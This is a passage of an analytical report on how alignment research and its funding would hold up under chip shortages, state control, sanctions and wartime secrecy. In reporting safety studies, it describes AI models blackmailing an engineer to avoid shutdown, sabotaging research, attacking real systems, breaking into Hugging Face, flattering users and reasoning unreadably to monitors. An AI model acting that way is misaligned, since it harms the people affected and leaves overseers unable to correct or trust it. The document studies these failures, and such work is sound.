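Researchers usually make a model organism by training an existing model a little further on a narrow set of examples. They save compute with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Creating the flaw can take little data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used only about 20 examples, shown repeatedly, to train models to flatter users.

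The experiments still rely on what other researchers publish. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reuses another team's published training settings, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses published data to examine whether narrow training reliably causes general misbehaviour. If a government classified new training recipes, outsiders could still use the old ones but would find it harder to check each other's latest claims.

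Researchers may also depend on a frontier company to judge their results. The team that trained flawed models in 20 to 75 minutes asked each one 240 questions four times. It then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model, to assess each model's 960 answers. If Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Flash, the team would have to find another judge and reassess the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

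An open model can do this job, though perhaps not as well. In *Ensemble Debates with Local Large Language Models for AI Alignment*, Sarabamoun (2025) ran 150 debates entirely on downloaded models, partly because companies change their closed models and old versions become unavailable. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored the debates and was also available as a debater, so it may have favoured arguments like its own. The paper also describes its rating scale inconsistently. The study is weak evidence that debate works, but it shows that somebody can run the whole experiment without a frontier company.

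Safety training often relies on a larger model to write good answers for a smaller one to imitate, but small models can sometimes produce their own. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) told small models that a request was harmful and should be refused, collected their refusals, and trained them on those. An open model from Meta filtered out unsafe answers. The smallest model tested had 600 million parameters. On one standard test, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68% to 40%, which is still far from safe, while its average reasoning score dropped by only one point. The work needed just two H100 chips.

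A chip shortage would probably reduce the quality of work on large models first. The flattery study trained models of 7 to 20 billion parameters from five random starting points, but 70-billion-parameter models from only one "due to compute constraints". Researchers can't tell from a single run whether a result was a fluke, so they would have the least reliable evidence about the models closest to the frontier.

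### Mathematical theory

Xu and colleagues' study is partly a theory paper. It examines methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the better one. The margin Δ is the logarithm of the better answer's probability divided by the worse answer's. In a simplified world with only two possible answers, the margin changes during training as

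dΔ/dt = β[(1 − ε)σ(−βΔ) − εσ(βΔ)].

Here β is a setting chosen by the researcher, ε is the fraction of pairs labelled the wrong way round, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With no labelling errors, the right-hand side is always positive, so the margin grows without limit, though more and more slowly. With errors, it stops growing at

Δ* = (1/β) ln((1 − ε)/ε).

To match real training, Xu and colleagues replaced β with β/4.4, a value they had fitted to data without errors. With β at 0.1, the adjusted formula predicts final margins of about 130, 97 and 61 for error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. They measured 114, 97 and 64. They also tested a related method whose training formula assumes that 5% of labels are wrong, regardless of the actual error rate. On a much larger dataset, its margin reached 832, while the original formula predicted 29. The theory correctly predicted that errors, or assuming them in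 training, would limit the margin, but predicting the limit required fitting a new constant.

Agent foundations research needs no chips, because theorists can do it with pen and paper. One of its classic problems is how to design an agent that people can switch off. If an agent expects 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off, it has a reason to disable the switch. If it also gets 10 points for being switched off, it loses that reason, but it still has no reason to keep the switch working.

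However, in 2026 many theorists also use frontier models. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades by devising a fast method, which does not rely on chance, for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. According to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, while they verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Aaronson says that such use has become standard. This is evidence about theoretical computer science rather than alignment theory, but both involve similar kinds of proof. Not every theorist works this way, and Xu and colleagues do not list AI as an important part of their methods.

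Theory needs little equipment, but it still depends on ideas from abroad. The American biochemists who published less after 1914 had lost touch with the latest foreign research, and the same could happen to theorists. Developers also may not use the theorems that theorists publish. Results about idealised agents are often hard to apply to a language model even in peacetime, so agent foundations could easily continue through a war and still fail the second test.

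### Formal verification

In formal verification, a program called a proof checker verifies every step of a proof that a system meets its specification. The checker runs on an ordinary computer, and its result does not depend on who wrote the proof. This makes formal verification a good use for AI, since people can rely on a proof that passes the check even if an unreliable model wrote it. They still have to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior.

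Writing the proofs used to take specialists years. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes one library, for RISC-V chips. The proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

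These proofs concern ordinary software, and nobody can yet write an exact specification for honesty. The technique is more useful to alignment researchers for checking the programs around a model, such as the software that confines it during a test. A proof about that software still holds when a stronger model replaces the old one, as long as the hardware and everything else the proof assumes stay the same.

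### How disruptions would affect this work

| Agenda | Chip shortage | State control of AI companies | Sanctions | Wartime secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of open models | Small studies continue, but few groups can build new toolkits | American companies may stop releasing open models | Fewer new Chinese models and less help with old ones | Outsiders can't learn whether their tools work on the newest models |
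| Model organisms | Fewer repeated runs on large models | Closed judges may become unavailable | Harder to exchange code and data | New training recipes may stay secret |
| Theory | AI help becomes more expensive | Outsiders may lose the best AI help | Fewer colleagues to extend and correct results | Theorists can't study new training methods |
| Formal verification | AI-written proofs become more expensive | Outsiders may lose the best proof-writing models | Harder to share proofs and software | Officials may classify flaws discovered during the work |

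None of these disruptions would normally stop the work, so all four agendas should pass the first test. The main exception is a ban on using Chinese models that researchers have already downloaded, which could force interpretability and model-organism groups to switch to older American or European models.

By the second test, interpretability and model organisms would do fairly well as long as publication stayed open, since company staff could try the published methods on their own models. If governments also imposed secrecy, the staff could still read the papers but could not tell outside researchers why a method had failed. Secrecy would hinder formal verification less, because a company can run the proof checker itself without talking to the people who wrote the proof.

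The third test is about relative speed. A group that owns a server could keep using it while the price of renting chips rose, so a shortage that halved the pace of capability research might slow the group's experiments very little. The shortage would barely affect a theorist who works with pen and paper. But a theorist who gets most ideas from a rented frontier model depends heavily on compute, even if the research budget includes no chips.

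### Do findings on small models hold at the frontier?

Some findings hold across many models. Xu and colleagues compared seven models and found that in all of them the margin kept growing under DPO and stayed small under a rival method. The models came from five developers and used different designs, but they had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the margin grew three times as fast in some as in others.

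Cammarata's essay reports similar results across a wider range, with models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model. Cammarata also trained improved versions of an old image model, at sizes differing by a factor of 300, and found them broadly understandable at every size. The original design still produced confusing neurons in its deeper layers, so the improvements mattered. A model with fewer neurons would have one that responded to cars in general, while a model with more would have separate neurons for different kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, techniques developed on small models should still be useful on large ones.

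Other measurements suggest that large models are harder to understand. Franco and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of a model's internal signals were better than chance at identifying the text that triggered those signals. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of the descriptions passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the much larger Gemma-2 2B. Size may not be the only reason, because GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M differ by 13 percentage points despite being similar in size.

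The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, looked at size more directly. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed on every token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. The increase was about sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in the Granite family, over a narrower range of sizes.

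This post, the group's first, did not test Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job. Both could be right, since each neuron in a large model might be easy to describe while a single answer involves too many neurons for anyone to follow.

Some behaviour may not appear in small models. Google DeepMind gave this as a reason for extending Gemma Scope 2 to a model with 27 billion parameters, though the biggest open models are still far larger. Model organisms have a similar weakness. A small model trained on 20 examples to flatter people is useful for trying out a remedy, but it may be a poor guide to a frontier model that developed a flaw during months of ordinary training and can recognise a test.

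Methods therefore seem more likely to transfer than measurements. A procedure for tracing circuits may work on the next model with some changes, but the share of neurons with one main job may not still be 90%, and a lie detector may not keep the same accuracy. If open releases stopped, this problem would grow as outsiders' models fell further behind. Researchers could keep improving their methods meanwhile, but they would have to check everything again when they regained access to newer models.

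### What would return to human speed?

If outsiders lost access to frontier models, proof-writing would probably slow down the most. Even if a specialist could verify each of the 123 libraries that Claude verified in only half a year, ten specialists would need about six years to verify them all. Theorists could still come up with their own ideas, as they did until recently, but they would take longer to find out which ones don't work. Checking a finished formal proof would be as fast as before.

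Without AI, describing the inside of a model would also take much longer. Franco and colleagues' automated system processed about 51,000 signals in five days. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than two working years. At ten minutes per neuron, a person would need about 26 years to describe the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. Researchers would have to go back to studying a few neurons or circuits at a time.

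Open models could prevent much of this loss, since the best are not far behind the closed ones. They would be weaker at proofs, where AI improved especially quickly in 2026, but they could still write neuron descriptions and judge answers. They are difficult to run, though, because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. The A100 chips that Xu and colleagues used have 40 gigabytes each, so a server with eight of them has only 320. A group could fit the model on eight 80-gigabyte chips, but it would then have to share that server between the AI assistant and its own experiments.

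## Which alignment work stops without the leading companies?

Some alignment work needs a frontier model's parameters, its training runs or records of its behavior in use, and usually only the company that built the model has these. If a war or a government order closed the companies to outsiders, part of this work would end and the rest would continue inside the companies, where nobody else could check it.

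### Training models to behave well

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed somebody, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime when it had the chance.

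The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but this helped only a little. They then had Claude write new examples under extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new examples, the AI more often reasoned about its values as well as doing the right thing, and the model learned much more from these examples.

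| Extra training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good actions in similar situations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

*Average over the three kinds of test.*

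In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The advice data also produced the best overall behaviour on a broader automated audit, whereas examples resembling the test mostly improved the test score.

Seven months later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, was less optimistic about Anthropic's alignment training, writing that it "often generalizes poorly".

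A university could afford this kind of training. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so training an open model with 32 billion parameters on 3 million tokens would take about 1.3 GPU-hours on A100 chips. Writing the examples would cost extra. A commenter on Hacker News points out that Anthropic has done similar research on open models of 8 and 32 billion parameters and released the trained versions.

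Outsiders can't test whether the lesson survives the rest of a frontier model's training. Companies later reward their models for completing huge numbers of tasks, which could undo earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement lasted through further training on a small Claude model, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was a fairly easy test. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's products. The company has used these methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, though it changed other things at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that details of Anthropic's training system may matter in ways they haven't documented.

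A chip shortage would do little harm to this work because it needs little compute, and sanctions would mainly deprive the team of some foreign colleagues. State control could change what the team teaches, because the same method could train a model on a constitution written by a defence ministry. The work would continue, its results would be used directly in that company's strongest models, and it could probably keep pace with them. But under wartime secrecy, other developers would not learn the method.

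### Supervising more work than people can read

Researchers outside the companies can study scalable oversight with open models, as Sarabamoun did with debates. The companies face this problem in practice, because their AI agents do far more work than their staff can read. Anthropic uses AI monitors to pick out the important parts. According to IT之家, one system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

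People therefore see one flagged conversation in 2,000. Only the company can check whether the monitors pick the right ones, by having people read a random sample of the rest. The sample would have to be large. If one in 1,000 of those conversations hid a serious problem, reviewers who read 300 would have a 74% chance of finding nothing. They would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

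Outsiders also lack examples of real failures. A separate Anthropic system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, which gave the company over 21,000 cases to study. At the same rate, a university whose agents took a million actions would expect about 21 cases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training and use as one of its three approaches, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

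A chip shortage would affect this work directly, because the monitors run on chips too. People could not replace them, because reading everything flagged in a week, at ten minutes per conversation, would take more than 400 full-time staff, more than Olson's count of safety staff at four companies combined. A company short of compute would probably have its monitors check a smaller share of the agents' work, though the share would stay the same if it cut agents and monitors equally.

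State control would add a shortage of reviewers, since only people with clearances could read conversations from classified projects. Sanctions could stop a company from using reviewers in some countries, but would otherwise matter little. Under secrecy, companies would stop publishing figures like Anthropic's, which appeared only in September. A company could still use its monitors' findings to improve its next model, but its competitors would not learn of them.

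### Interpretability in live products

Monitors that read only what a model writes are becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work, now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That research includes monitors that read a model's internal activity. Some monitors on Anthropic's live products are already based on tools that translate this activity into text, though the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also investigates incidents, such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems,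 to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn towards practical problems a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

Researchers outside the leading companies can still use the methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads out the concepts a model uses partway through its calculations. They released the code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, so anybody can repeat the demonstration. But a monitor for Claude has to read Claude's internal activity while customers use it, which requires Claude's parameters and the live conversations. An investigator who wants to know why Claude attacked a system needs the version of the model that did it.

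In a chip shortage, a company might turn off the monitors that use the most compute or run them only on suspicious conversations. A government in control of the company would probably prefer the team's new priorities to its older, long-term research, and outside groups with open models might have to take over much of that research.

Sanctions or a new order like the one in June 2026 could remove foreign researchers from the team. Secrecy would leave the monitors running but hide their findings. Lindsey considers explaining misbehaviour clearly to the public part of the team's job, and that work would stop. The remaining work could keep pace with new models better than outside research, because the team can adapt its tools before each release.

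### Independent evaluation before release

An outside evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts this access into three levels. The study draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It received financial or other support from Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get.

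| Level | What the evaluator can do | Main security risk | Likely arrangement under security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the answers | Finding jailbreaks, or copying the model by asking many questions | Cleared testers from several organisations |
| Grey-box | Also see how likely the model thought each possible token was, read more documents and give the model extra training | Removing safeguards or adding hidden flaws | Cleared testers using an isolated copy |
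| White-box | Inspect the parameters, internal activity and training data | Theft or an accidental leak | A few cleared specialists at a secure site, or nobody from outside |

*The last column is an inference from the risks. Hurel and colleagues do not say which levels would survive a security crisis.*

The risks do not rise steadily with the level of access. Hurel and colleagues rate changing a model as more dangerous overall than reading its internals, and even grey-box evaluators can change it through extra training. A company could reduce that danger by giving evaluators a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. A leak is harder to undo. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its parameters, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

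Hurel and colleagues recommend many safeguards that would fit a classified project well, such as background checks on staff, secure computing areas that data can't leave, recorded sessions and passwords that expire automatically. They also suggest setting an evaluator's access according to clearance. So evaluation at all three levels could technically continue under secrecy, though with far fewer evaluators and no public reports.

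Losing white-box access would weaken the results even if black-box tests continued. A tester who can only ask questions may see that a model behaves well without learning whether it recognised the test, which reading its internal activity might reveal.

Outside access was improving in late 2026. According to Globaia, METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, where it had internal data and scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, announce a first pilot between OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. They want independent evaluators to work inside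 a developer and test specific safety claims, such as the claim that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents.

Working inside an AI company doesn't guarantee researchers access to the model they need to study. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

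Independent evaluation would suffer under all four disruptions. METR says AI companies have given it access to, and free use of, their models for evaluations and research, which a company short of chips might withdraw. State control could replace private testers with government ones. Sanctions would exclude evaluators in some countries. European rules offer some protection in peacetime, since companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". An American company that had to choose between this promise and a US secrecy order would probably obey the order.

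This agenda is the most likely of the five to end for outsiders. They could still test models that reached the public, but their warnings would come too late to affect the release. If governments kept the strongest models to themselves, outsiders would never test them, and evaluation would fall further behind with each new version.

### Automated alignment research

Automated alignment research depends on frontier models because researchers use them to do the work and also want to study them. The best public measure of how far this automation has gone is still Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's research and development, including capability research, in August 2026.

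According to IT之家, Anthropic arrived at the figure by collecting about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and grouping them into 378 categories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge rated the AI's role on a six-step scale. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with complete autonomy. Because Claude both gathered the evidence and gave the ratings, the 26% could easily be too high or too low.

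Globaia reports an outside check by METR, which visited Anthropic and found that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, these estimates put the pace without AI help at 1.2 times the old rate, so losing that help would slow the work by about 40%. Alignment tasks are often less well specified, so AI may help less with them and the loss could be smaller.

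Bad work is also hardest to catch on vague tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that errors in automated alignment research can be hard to spot, even when the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone. An engineer can time a new algorithm to see if it is faster, but there is no comparable test for whether a safety argument has considered every way a model might go wrong, so reviewers have to rely on judgement.

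If developers train AI researchers to produce work that reviewers approve of, the training will remove obvious mistakes first and leave convincing ones. Reviewers also know the mistakes people tend to make, but an AI may make different ones. And many copies of one model can miss the same flaws. If five independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time. If five copies of a model have the same 30% chance but always make the same mistakes, all five will miss it 30% of the time, so using five is no better than using one.

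The effects of a chip shortage and a loss of access to frontier models would multiply. For example, a nonprofit might rent a frontier model to run 100 AI researchers. If a shortage raised prices fourfold, it could afford only 25. If a government order then withdrew the model, the group might switch to an open one that does half as much useful work in the same time. That would leave it with an eighth of its original AI research capacity, before counting the chips needed for experiments. The company that built the frontier model would also face the shortage but would keep its access. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise treats sufficient compute as a condition for AI that can design its own successor.

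Sanctions could cut off a foreign group's account and its rented computers on the same day. Under state control, managers can move AI systems from alignment research to capability work with a new instruction, whereas people who joined a company to work on safety might object or resign. Under secrecy, the AI systems could produce more findings than ever, but only cleared staff and other AI systems would review them. Outside groups would keep working with open models and fall behind. The closed project could keep up its pace of experiments and still learn little if many of its results were wrong.

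### Ended work and closed work

| Agenda | Outside the companies | Inside a closed project | What outsiders could no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for good behaviour | Continues on open models | Continues | Which values the newest models learn |
| Scalable oversight | Continues with small experiments | Continues with fewer reviewers | How many serious problems the monitors miss |
| Interpretability in live products | Ends, though work on methods continues | Continues | Whether staff interpreted an incident correctly |
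| Evaluation before release | Ends | Government and cleared testers take over | What the testers tried and what they found |
| Automated alignment research | Slows greatly | Continues, if managers give it compute | Whether the findings are true |

*Likely results if a government closed the leading companies to outsiders and classified their research.*

Work kept secret is easier to recover than work that has stopped. A government could publish secret training methods after a war, and outside researchers could then test them. But nobody can go back and evaluate a model before its release, and a nonprofit that has laid off its evaluators may need years to replace them.

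However, a closed project could appear to pass all three tests of survival while producing bad research, because the tests don't measure whether the findings are correct. Its staff would still be working, possibly alongside the people building the strongest models, and it could have plenty of chips. Training on examples that resembled the evaluation brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues noticed because they also ran broader evaluations. A secret team with a deadline might have stopped at the good score, and no outsider could have objected.

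## Would the funding survive?

Alignment research gets its money from AI companies, a small group of very rich donors, governments, and AI company staff who plan to give away some of their shares. Most of this money depends on AI and technology companies doing well, so a war that stopped the supply of chips could also cut grants.

### Who pays in 2026

AI companies pay for the largest teams, and they would not run out of cash quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before going public. Employing 200 safety researchers at $2 million a year each (both invented figures) would cost $400 million a year, or 0.3% of that cash. But Anthropic had committed roughly $800 billion to compute, and a company that lost revenue while owing that much would look for savings everywhere.

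Outside investors would struggle to force Anthropic to cut safety research, because a company owned by its seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The law also requires Anthropic to balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. This lets its managers protect alignment research but does not require them to spend any particular amount on it.

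Outside the companies, the best overview of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform that makes and hosts grants.

| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
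| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | Unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |
| Eight smaller funders | Various | $62 million | $238 million |

*Many figures are estimates. They cover AI safety in the wide sense, including policy, and count some money twice because funders give to one another.*

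On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the total in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026. Its own count, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $168 million for technical safety, security and training in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026.

Several of the new grants last for years. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, Epoch AI will get $68 million over three, and a new alignment organisation called Resolution will get $160 million. Those groups could keep working through the start of a war, as long as Coefficient Giving paid the grants as promised.

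A research group with several funders may still depend on one fortune. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. Moskovitz now helps fund both, and provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving is trying to attract other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, more than $200 million of its giving that year came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation Tuna and Moskovitz set up. That is up to a fifth of the more than $1 billion it gave to all causes.

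Government funding is smaller, and some of it comes from the same industry. The British AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British safety and security research $250 million worth of compute over five years, but it would have good reason to deliver late during a chip shortage.

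### How fast the wealth moves

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 showed how quickly this wealth can rise and fall. The company sold shares at $83. According to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), they reached $115.10 on 19 November, their first day of trading, fell 36% to $73.85 on 25 November, and then rose 64% to close at $121.04 on 3 December. The swings were larger because few of the company's shares were available to trade.

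*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company has put 846.8 million shares into a charitable vehicle called the Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth about $63 billion at their low and $102 billion on 3 December. The difference is more than 20 times what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about another $23 billion, and Anthropic will add up to three shares for each one they give. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though the filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

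Nobody knows how much of this will go to alignment research. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found global health and animal welfare charities hoping for a share too. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If a war started before then, the value of their gifts would fall before they could sell.

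A war over Taiwan would hit AI shares much harder than November's events did. Nvidia lost more than 29% of its value between the end of October and 20 November, mostly after its chief executive resigned, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Its factories and suppliers were all still working at the time.

AI shares do not always fall together. Ruchica S (2026), in *Nvidia Fell 14% After Jensen Huang Quit. Why Did AMD Rise?*, reports that Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom gained in early trading the day Huang resigned, presumably because investors expected them to win customers from Nvidia. But all three companies rely on TSMC, so owning shares in all of them would give a donor little protection against a blockade.

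### Would donors cut their grants?

Donors have previously stopped or reduced grants after losing money. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a foundation that had planned to become one of the field's largest funders. Other donors replaced only part of the money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*.

A milder case from the same year is probably a better guide. Meta's share price roughly halved in the first half of 2022. That July, the charity evaluator GiveWell announced that it expected $350 million from Coefficient Giving that year instead of $500 million. This 30% cut was smaller than the fall in Meta's shares, but Moskovitz and Tuna also owned other assets, so the comparison can't show exactly how they responded to their losses.

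Donors may also have more money than they can currently spend well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but have very few people to find and check projects. If a shortage of staff is what limits giving, a donor with far more money than they give could lose half of it without cutting any grants. Donors who spend a fixed share of their wealth each year would still give less after such a loss.

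### One nonprofit after a crash

A hypothetical nonprofit spends $10 million a year, including $2 million on compute. It has $10 million in the bank. Its main donor gives $8 million a year, and other donors give $2 million.

The main donor has a portfolio of $1 billion, mostly in AI shares, and gives away 5% of it a year, or $50 million. A war cuts the portfolio by 60% to $400 million. The donor still gives 5%, now $20 million, and cuts every grant in proportion, so the nonprofit gets $3.2 million instead of $8 million.

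| What happens next | Yearly income | Yearly costs | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors keep giving | $5.2 million | $10 million | 25 months |
| Other donors also cut by 60% | $4 million | $10 million | 20 months |
| The same, and compute costs double | $4 million | $12 million | 15 months |
| The same, but the nonprofit cuts its total costs to $7 million at once | $4 million | $7 million | 40 months |
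| All donations stop and compute costs double | None | $12 million | 10 months |

Replacing much of Taiwan's chip production would take at least three years, and only the nonprofit that made deep cuts immediately would last that long. Its managers would have to lay off good researchers while it still seemed to have plenty of money. If they waited a year before making the same cuts, they would have only $2 million left, enough for another eight months.

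The donor's rule does as much damage as the crash. The portfolio would have to grow by 150% to get from $400 million back to $1 billion, which would take almost ten years at 10% a year. The donor could instead keep giving $50 million a year, and the money would last eight years even with no growth. A donor who thinks the next few years will decide whether AI goes well has a strong reason to do that.

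The example also assumes that the nonprofit keeps its reserves in cash. If it had invested them in the same shares as its donor, twelve months of reserves would have shrunk to less than five months.

### What wartime governments pay for

Governments could easily afford to replace the lost donations. If every funder in Manifund's table cut its giving by 60%, the field would lose about $1.1 billion a year. The US military spends around $140 billion a year on research, development and testing, so less than 1% of that would fill the gap.

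The Second World War greatly increased research funding. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent roughly half a billion dollars on work such as radar, better fuses for shells, and penicillin. It relied on large contracts with institutions that could start at once, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alone received more than $116 million.

But the same mobilization took people away from basic research and teaching. Vannevar Bush, who ran the office, wrote in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* that much of its work had applied existing scientific knowledge. He estimated a shortfall of about 150,000 new science and technology graduates. A similar mobilization could keep a generation of new researchers from entering alignment research.

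The Korean War had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The new National Science Foundation, set up to pay for basic research, asked Congress for $14 million for 1952 and got $3.5 million, while military research budgets grew rapidly. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for research that had no direct link to a military purpose. The rule affected AI laboratories, which had relied on broad military grants.

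Fear of a rival can also help basic research when there is no fighting to pay for. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress raised the National Science Foundation's budget from $40 million to $134 million in one year. Prolonged tension over Taiwan might therefore be better for alignment theory than a war.

Some alignment topics already attract military money. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which pays for university work on interpretability, AI control and reliability. Its awards are about $1.5 million for one year. DARPA earlier paid to put the formally verified seL4 software into an unmanned helicopter. Teams working on these topics might end a war with larger budgets.

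Agent foundations research and work on risks that are still years away would be much less useful to the military. Foreign groups could also lose out, because AI Forge's current call accepts only American universities. And a government programme that started in the second year of a war would come too late for a nonprofit that had closed in the first.

### Grants that can't cross borders

A donor may still have money but no legal way to send it. US sanctions can stop foreign donors as well as American ones, because banks usually process dollar payments through the United States. A Swedish foundation paying a Chinese university in dollars could have its transfer frozen in New York.

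China has its own controls. Since 2017, it has required foreign nonprofits to have either a registered office there or an approved Chinese partner to carry out projects, so Beijing could stop foreign grants without passing a new law. Astralis, which has British and Swedish branches and supports AI safety work in Asia, including China, would face pressure from both sides.

Currency controls can restrict funding even between close allies. Britain introduced exchange controls when war began in 1939 and did not abolish them until 1979. For much of that time, a British donor needed official permission to send a large sum to an American laboratory. Changes in exchange rates can also reduce funding. If the dollar fell by 20% against the pound, a London group funded by an American grant would lose a fifth of its budget, even if no donor changed a decision. The dollar has often risen in a crisis,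 though, which would help that group.

Joint programmes can avoid some of these problems if each country pays its own researchers. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that joined the British-led Alignment Project through a Canadian research programme. They can work on shared priorities with money that doesn't have to leave Canada.

### Should donors own what they fear?

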